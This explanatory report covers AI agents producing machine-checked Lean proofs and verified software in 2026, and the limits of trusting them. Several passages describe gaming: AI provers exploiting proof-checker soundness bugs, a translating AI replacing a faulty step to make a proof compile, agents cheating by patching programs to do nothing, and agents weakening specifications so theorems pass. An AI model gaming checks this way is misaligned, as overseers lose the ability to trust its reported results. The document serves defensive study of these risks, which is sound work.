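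Claude's first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of what they had proved and what remained, and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform for the successful run, says agents also duplicated each other's work. The project was too large for any single agent to keep track of, and the agents had no shared record of how its parts fitted together. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, still came from the failed attempts.

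The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements in one shared graph. Suppose an agent wants to prove a theorem T and sees that it would follow from two lemmas, L₁ and L₂. The agent writes a Lean proof of T that assumes both lemmas, and Lean checks it immediately. The platform then lists L₁ and L₂ as open problems that any agent can work on. HTPS used a similar graph, but its nodes were goals within one short proof, and it used a formula to choose which goal to expand. On Prove2Me, each node is a separate theorem, and the agents choose what to work on.

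The agents' memory was unreliable, so they used the graph to see which statements were open and what depended on them. Prove2Me also stored statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent could use a lemma without compiling its proof. Each statement had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing results instead of proving them again.

Agents could waste days trying to prove a false lemma, so other agents usually checked each statement first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that passed one such review on the last day before another agent found a counterexample by working out a specific case. The agents' estimates of difficulty were also unreliable. They expected one step to take weeks, but an agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

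By the end of the second day, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The only mathematics or Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally gave advice on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The run used dozens of agents and about six billion output tokens (the units of text that a language model produces), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The agents ran on a general-purpose research model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1. Smaller projects need far less. In three days, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

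Prove2Me checked each theorem only against the statements it relied on, so it would have accepted circular proofs in which A depends on B and B depends on A. After the platform marked the last theorem as proved, the team therefore rebuilt the entire proof as a single Lean project. The rebuilt proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel, accepted every part.

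The proof is much less useful as a library than you would expect from its size. The agents proved the theorems of Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. After an upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. The proof settles the theorem, but mathematicians who want to build on it would have to rewrite much of it. Proofs about software would face a similar problem, because programs change all the time.

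### Larger formalizations

On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by around a hundred mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

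*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published literature, along with many minor errors. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which they had to find another proof. The classification still holds, but checking every step in Lean exposed gaps that generations of expert readers had missed.

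In November Axiom formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, in 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the result as a library whose definitions and theorems other proofs can import. Researchers disagree about whether such libraries will be well designed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

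### New theorems

All these projects formalized results that mathematicians already accepted. OpenAI has also used AI to settle open problems. In September 2026 it released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches unbounded speed in finite time. Jiang and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, producing some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours.

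A collection of 722 papers followed in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI had posed around 4,000 problems and selected results for release, so the number of papers doesn't give a success rate.

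Later that month, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. A committee of physicists examined the work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first formal statement was a bit too weak to establish the result, but that the construction passed stronger tests they devised. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

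In November OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It held that a path along the edges can join any two corners in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Francisco Santos had refuted a stricter version in 2010, but only by showing that some paths must be about 5% longer than that version allowed (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under linear constraints, walks from corner to corner, so the new result means that no version of it can be fast from every starting corner. At the same time, OpenAI announced a different method, whose number of arithmetic steps has a polynomial bound that does not depend on how many digits the input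 numbers have. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

In the newest result, dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere but cannot be matched to it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space. The accompanying papers argue that infinitely many exist.

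### Why the statement matters more outside mathematics

The Fermat project's goal fits on one line, and nobody disputes its meaning. The agents wrote thousands of other statements, some of them false, but these could not undermine the result because Lean would not accept a proof of a false lemma, and the final theorem could not rest on an unproved one. Only a mistake in the statement of the goal could have led to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

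Even stating the right goal for Yang–Mills theory took expert work, because the idea came from physics. But once the committee had chosen its tests, whether the construction passed them was a purely mathematical question that required no laboratory measurements.

In a theorem about an AI system, the goal includes a specification φ and assumptions A about the world. Better provers make it easier to prove that φ follows from A, and finding proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle. But they don't show whether φ expresses what people want or whether A is true. For example, a proof that an agent obeys a spending limit may assume that the agent has only one account. The proof couldn't reveal a second account, so somebody would have to check with the bank.

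## Can a proof written by an AI be trusted?

A machine-checked proof can still mislead people in two ways. The checker may have a bug and accept an invalid proof, or the proof may be valid but prove a different theorem from the one readers think it proves. Both happened in 2026, and AI systems were involved each time.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. As of July 2026, the conjecture had been neither proved nor disproved.

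On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan found that the proof relied on a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can prove `False` can also prove that a spending checker with no limit keeps its owner within budget. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

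The flaw was a missing check. When a user defines certain new types of data, the kernel generates auxiliary definitions and checks those. In rare cases, the auxiliary definitions left out a piece of the user's definition, so the kernel never checked it. People writing ordinary Lean wouldn't have run into this, because the part of Lean that translates their text for the kernel does check that piece. The disproof bypassed the translator by using a small program to send a definition straight to the kernel.

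Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura thought this was misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, and the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from. He also stressed that the bug was a programming mistake and didn't affect Lean's logic. There are good reasons to trust that logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

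### Eight bugs in three months

Proof checkers have had other bugs besides the Collatz one. In March 2026, de Moura reported in *Who Watches the Provers?* that a search with Claude's help had found seven defects in Rocq. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then examined the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more. He also reported three other bugs, which Lean's September release fixed.

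A soundness bug is a defect that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. The release notes *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) together list eight confirmed soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. AI helped find all eight, which were fixed between July and September.

The September release fixed three bugs. In one, the kernel saved time by storing and combining its results about which expressions were equal, so the result of a new check could depend on which checks it had run before. In another, a counter overflowed and corrupted memory, but only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free. A mathematician seems unlikely to trigger either by accident, and the developers say that all three bugs needed deliberately constructed input.

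An AI prover might well construct such input, much as HTPS exploited rounding errors to prove that 2 = 3. In a thread about a faulty proof from a DeepSeek prover, one Lean user remarked that DeepSeek had apparently not put the final proof through a normal Lean compilation, which would have caught the problem (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

De Moura expects more of this. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he commented on the Collatz report (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). According to Brossard's security advisory, such bugs matter outside mathematics because the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the design matches its specification. If a manufacturer had used Lean for that proof, somebody would have to recheck it on a repaired kernel before relying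 on the certificate.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, blames Lean's design, arguing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that its kernel does too much. Isabelle starts from a few axioms and derives recursive data types from them. This is tedious, but it keeps the code for these types outside the kernel, where a bug can't lead to a contradiction. Lean builds them into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, proof assistants with smaller kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

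Lean's history supports him to some extent. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster, and introduced bugs. However, nobody had used models as capable as those of 2026 to look for bugs in Lean 3.

### Why two checkers are not two independent chances

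The chance that a random invalid proof gets past two checkers is irrelevant when the proof's author is trying to fool them both. If each checker accepts one invalid proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, that chance is one in a million. But the author can search for a single invalid proof that both checkers accept.

The Collatz disproof shows how two unrelated bugs can combine. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that Lean skipped, but it lacked a check for a different kind of expression. Because Lean accepted anything in that part, the proof could put an expression there that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week and its developer had already fixed it, but the disproof passed a slightly older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

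Checkers can also share a bug, because one copies another's code or because their programmers misunderstand a rule in the same way. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was a port of the official code. Even nanoda, a separate implementation in another programming language, Rust, accepted the invalid proof behind one of the bugs fixed in the September release.

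Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all the additional bugs Selsam had found by then. People looking for bugs built these test cases, so they are not quite the kind of case Paulson meant, but they show that a second checker blocks some attacks. Nobody knows how many bugs remain in each checker, so it is unclear how much harder a second checker makes a successful attack.

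### Checks for a proof from a stranger

Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The last row of this table adds checking proofs with several kernels, which became much easier later in 2026.

| Check | What it detects | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Missing steps and placeholders in the theorem itself | Placeholders in the lemmas it uses |
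| List of axioms | Placeholders anywhere, and axioms the author added | Theorems stored without going through the kernel |
| Replay of the stored proofs in a fresh process | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Code that attacks the computer or changes what the statement means |
| Comparator | A statement that differs from the user's own | Kernel bugs, and mistakes in the user's own statement |
| Comparator with several kernels | Bugs that affect only some of the kernels | Attacks that fool every kernel, and mistakes in the user's own statement |

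The list of axioms a proof depends on is quick to read and surprisingly useful. A normal Lean proof uses at most three standard axioms. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tiny fake proof that passed Lean's checks. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and trust the answer, and for one extreme input the compiled version of a text operation disagreed with its logical definition. The fake proof used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick was visible in the list of axioms, which included a fourth entry for the compiled calculation.

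Comparator checks Lean proofs from untrusted sources. Building a Lean project runs its author's code, which could tamper with the computer or change the meaning of the symbols in the theorem. For example, a malicious library could redefine ≤ so that s ≤ 100 is true for every s. To prevent this, the user writes the intended statement in a separate challenge file, leaves the proof blank and lists the permitted axioms, according to the tool's page on Reservoir. Comparator builds the author's project in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem matches the challenge.

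Jason Rute had called for a tool like comparator in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). He was willing for it to reject some valid proofs, provided that it never accepted an invalid one. Comparator has not quite met that standard, because it relies on the kernel. The Collatz bug could be exploited even through comparator, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, and so could one of the bugs that Selsam found.

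### Proving that the checker is right

A more ambitious defence is to prove that a checker never accepts a proof of `False`. Carneiro began this work with Lean4Lean, a checker that could process all of Mathlib and ran only 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The proof of its correctness was far from complete, and he had to downgrade some theorems about Lean's logic to conjectures after finding an error in his earlier pen-and-paper proof. The argument that Lean is consistent still held, because it could avoid the faulty step. By July 2026 the verification still did not cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura says that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

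A different checker, con-leche, was proved sound first, in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a model in set theory in which all of them hold. No model can make `False` hold, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The extra assurance doesn't slow checking down, as con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

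This proof has assumptions too. It assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through an invalid proof about its replacement. The proof also describes con-leche's source code, while a computer runs the compiled version. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. This helps because Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

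A user can now run a proof through the official kernel, a version of it hardened against memory corruption, and four other kernels with one command. Large proofs are still hard to check. Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to examine its Fermat proof, ran out of memory compiling the code and succeeded only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, and says the current way of running external checkers will not scale that far.

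### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

In a November post on the Xena blog, Buzzard asks four questions of anyone who claims that Lean has verified a result. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but somebody who understands the subject has to answer the first.

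Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition meant to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The definition looks right and Lean compiles it, but the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition should have required a, b and c to be positive. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover the mistake, because a sound checker will not accept a proof of a false statement.

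A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the primes add up exactly to the target with a condition based on Lean's subtraction, in which 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis tested 999,998 targets, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6. Trying the statement on one other number, such as 20, would have exposed the mistake.

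Readers can misunderstand what a Lean proof covers even when nobody intends to deceive them. About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but saying that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" easily gives that impression.

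Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same problem on a smaller scale. The AI agents that wrote a website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. All six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved. The agents listed twenty further discrepancies, mostly cases where a file proved something about its own definition and the page described the real thing that the definition stood for. The audit was small and AI agents did the reading, but no kernel can detect the kinds of errors it found.

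### When the statement is thousands of lines long

Anyone competent in Lean can spot the missing condition in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that belong to no general family. Most of these definitions are not yet in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have reviewed. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, one proposed Lean version needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

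Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the simple-groups statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group, the theorem would be false, and no proof of it could exist. This reasoning works for a long and delicate classification because nearly any error would make the theorem false. It doesn't work for an agent's spending limit, because leaving the agent's second bank account out of the specification makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the specification is complete.

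Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates a proof gets credit when the result compiles, so it may replace a faulty step with one that works. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

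Researchers have proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. This limits fully automatic translation, but it doesn't prevent a person from reading a particular statement and deciding whether it means what they want.

### What a checked proof is worth

For a long time almost nobody tried to game proof checkers, so their reputation for being hard to game was largely untested. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work, and the people who worked on it had no reason to look for holes in the checker. A small kernel, the part of a checker that verifies each step, is an excellent defence against honest mistakes, but it is less reliable against capable AI systems. Lean's kernel turned out to have at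 least eight holes, and also checking proofs with nanoda, a separate checker for Lean, would not have protected against all of them.

The record since then is more encouraging. Each repair is permanent, and anyone who kept a proof's files can recheck them with the repaired kernel. An attacker now needs a single proof that gets past six checks, two of which use kernels with machine-checked guarantees. That may still be possible, but it is much harder than it was in July.

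A careful user who receives a proof from an unknown AI should therefore write the statement independently, using reviewed definitions where they exist, and test it on a few examples, including extreme values such as zero. The user should then run comparator with only the three standard axioms permitted, recheck the exported proof with up-to-date versions of all the kernels, and repeat the recheck whenever someone finds a new soundness bug. A proof that passes these checks deserves more confidence than an ordinary published one, which may have gaps like those in the simple-groups papers.

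Without these steps, the proof is worth much less. If the AI wrote both the theorem and the proof, and nobody has read the theorem, a successful check shows only that the AI has proved some theorem, which may not be the intended one.

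## Can provers certify the software that AI systems write?

Writing software is the most common consequential task that AI agents do, and the one best suited to proofs, because a program is a formal object and people can often state exactly what it should do. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than hand-written code with "all its artisanal bugs". For decades, though, proofs about software were too expensive for almost everyone.

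### What seL4 cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel controls a computer's memory and which programs may communicate, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 a team in Australia completed an Isabelle proof that seL4's C code behaves as its specification describes. The code has 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Building the kernel took about two person-years and verifying it took about twenty, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

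Changing a verified program also takes extra work, because the proof has to change with the code. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the seL4 team called the art of keeping such repairs small "proof engineering".

Verification was expensive, but it held up in a test against attackers. In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which rebuilt the software of several vehicles around verified components. One was an unmanned Boeing helicopter that used seL4 to keep its programs apart. Professional attackers started with control of the camera software, which ran on unverified Linux, and in a few weeks of trying could not get from there to the flight controls. Their failure doesn't prove that no attack could succeed.

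### How to prove a program correct

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. Here is a program that finds the largest number in a list `a` of `n` numbers:

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

The precondition is that the list has n numbers and n is at least 1. The postcondition is that m is in the list and no number in the list is larger than m.

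The loop is the hard part because it can run any number of times. The prover needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, and m is the largest of the first i numbers. This is true at the start, when i is 1 and m is a[0]. Each pass preserves it because the program compares m with the next number and keeps the larger. When the loop ends, i equals n, so m is the largest number in the list. The loop must end because n − i shrinks by 1 on every pass and can't fall below 0.

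The same invariant shows that the program is memory safe, meaning it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. The positions in the list run from 0 to n − 1, and inside the loop i is at least 1 and less than n, so a[i] is always in the list. If the programmer had typed `i <= n` by mistake, the last pass would read one place past the end, and this step of the proof would fail. Attackers use errors like this to steal data from neighbouring memory, and a program that writes past the end can let them take over the machine.

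Memory safety is a much weaker property than functional correctness, which requires a program to meet its full postcondition. For example, a program that always returned a[0] would be memory safe but would usually give the wrong answer.

In Dafny, a language built for verified programming, the programmer supplies the invariant and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that people often have to add more hints when the solver gets stuck, and that most developers have never learned the logic this requires.

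All of this concerns source code, the text that the programmer wrote. The computer runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source, and the compiler may have bugs. One remedy is to verify the compiler, as the CompCert project did for C, with eight lines of proof for every line of compiler code. Another is to prove the theorem about the machine code directly, which Leip (2026) prefers in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. These proofs are longer, but nobody has to trust the compiler, and one model of the processor covers programs from every language. Length matters less when an AI writes the proofs. Both of the large studies from autumn 2026 worked on machine code.

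### 123 libraries that don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with a company called Theorem. The work started from fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain short test programs, called fuzz harnesses, for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Each harness takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library under test.

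Anthropic and Theorem turned these harnesses into theorems. They compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a simple and openly documented type of processor. The compiler inserted extra checks that make the program crash as soon as it misuses memory, so that "never crashes" also rules out memory errors that would normally pass unnoticed. Software then generated a formal statement, and Claude had to prove it in Rocq:

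for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it arranges the program's memory.

Claude proved statements of this kind for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, about 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of around 180 million lines.

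Nobody can prove that a program with a reachable crash never crashes, so failed proof attempts led Claude to hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library, and software generated a new statement for the patched version.

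This arrangement encourages cheating, because the easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing. Lim and colleagues report that the system therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit. People did not write the individual statements or need to read the proofs, but they do have to trust the harnesses, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq itself.

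Anthropic released the proofs for programs that needed no patches, along with specifications that Claude had failed to prove. The 239 harnesses are therefore the successes from a larger set. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies only to the patched version, so it gives no assurance to anyone still running the old one.

A more serious limit is that hardly anyone runs these programs in the form that Claude verified. The proofs cover single-threaded RISC-V programs that have a fixed amount of memory and are linked to musl, a compact C standard library. Most people use x86 or ARM processors and a larger C library, glibc. For x86 users, the proofs are good evidence that the source code is free of certain errors, but they do not cover the compiled program on their machine.

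Proofs for x86 are possible but messier than for RISC-V. In Leip's comparison of routines that check whether two pieces of text are equal, the musl version compiles to 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the version that glibc chose on the project's x86 processor has 316. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began work in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof about a complete run of a small x86 program with glibc. The theorem assumes one model of processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up.

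### What a fuzz test leaves out

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for more than a decade, object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications. They illustrate the problem with an invented library that lets a program open data, read it in pieces any number of times, and close it. Each read should copy the number of bytes requested or the number remaining, whichever is smaller. The library mistakenly compares the request with the total size of the data instead of with what remains.

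Suppose a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte piece of data, then tries to read 40 more. Only 24 remain, but the library checks the request against the total length of 64, so it copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The mistake has no effect on a first read because all the data remains. The theorem that this harness never crashes is therefore true for every input, yet any ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

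Calling the library's functions in random order can cause crashes that are the caller's fault, for example by reading before opening anything. Lim and colleagues instead propose "verification harnesses", which interpret the input bytes as a list of function calls and make only the calls that the library's rules permit. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that follows the rules. AI agents extract the rules from the code and its documentation, and the researchers then check the harnesses by hand. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder, since they must cover sequences of calls of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

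The rules are now part of the specification, and an agent can get them wrong. If the agent forbids two reads in a row, it makes the theorem easier to prove and hides the bug again.

Fuzz harnesses also vary in how much they check. Some only look for crashes, so a library that returned the wrong answer every time would pass. Others also test that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and the theorem then includes that property. In at least one case, Anthropic went further and had Claude prove functional correctness, showing that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for that format.

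### Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a study of a single library and much deeper properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, examined libsignal, which handles encryption for the messaging app Signal. A no-crash theorem would be of little use here, since a library that sent every message unencrypted might never crash. They proved these properties instead:

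- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper can't learn the secret that two phones agree on when a conversation starts.
- **Authentication:** each phone is really communicating with the other, and not with an impostor.
- **Forward secrecy:** somebody who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

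The team used two styles of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key, and covers every way an attacker could intercept, replay or recombine messages. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and limits an attacker's chance of success, assuming the underlying encryption methods are hard to break. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover only attackers who use ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against quantum computers.

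The theorems concern unmodified library code compiled for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that an AI agent drafted the specifications in Lean with human guidance, and that experts reviewed every one before the proof work began. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by weakening the theorem.

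The project took four weeks. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. (The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives a lower figure of over three million.) People must still trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's source code. An error in those lines could make all the proofs worthless. The agents also picked out about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

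To test whether the theorems were strong enough to rule out real bugs, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the program. The agents proved that each copy violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is a good way to catch a specification that is too weak, although it only covers known bugs. The 123-library study could have used it on a larger scale.

The proofs apply to a small command-line program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations. They do not cover key generation, so an attacker could still guess the keys if a phone produced predictable ones. Ganglani adds that the project did not check for crashes or memory leaks, and did not cover the Signal app itself. An app could use the verified library correctly and still copy each message to an advertiser before encrypting it.

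### The price now

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, a 2026 paper on verifying Rust code, describes a project in which agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. The average cost was a few dollars per line of code verified, but it varied widely between algorithms and models. At that rate, verifying a program the length of seL4 would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, while twenty person-years of expert work would cost millions. The comparison is rough because cryptographic code in Rust is probably easier to verify than an operating-system kernel in C.

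In benchmarks for verified coding, an AI is given a formal specification and must write a program with a proof that it meets the specification. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues reported that off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of such tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably due to the solvers that fill in many proof steps in Dafny and Verus, although the tasks also differed. These scores are more than a year old, and agents have since verified whole libraries, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The benchmark also supplies the specifications, so the scores don't cover the work of writing them, which has become the bottleneck.

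### Bugs in verified software

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. One example is the zlib library that an AI converted into Lean. De Moura quotes its theorem that decompression undoes compression for all data smaller than 1 GB. The blog kirancodes reports that someone then fuzzed the verified library and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program.

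The theorem was still true, because it treats data as a mathematical sequence of bytes, which can't overflow. The runtime, which stores these sequences in memory, lies outside the proof. A proof about the complete program's machine code would have had to include the runtime, and would have failed at the overflow.

The theorem has another gap, unrelated to the runtime, because it covers only files that the library itself compressed. It places no condition on what the decompressor does with a malformed file sent by an attacker.

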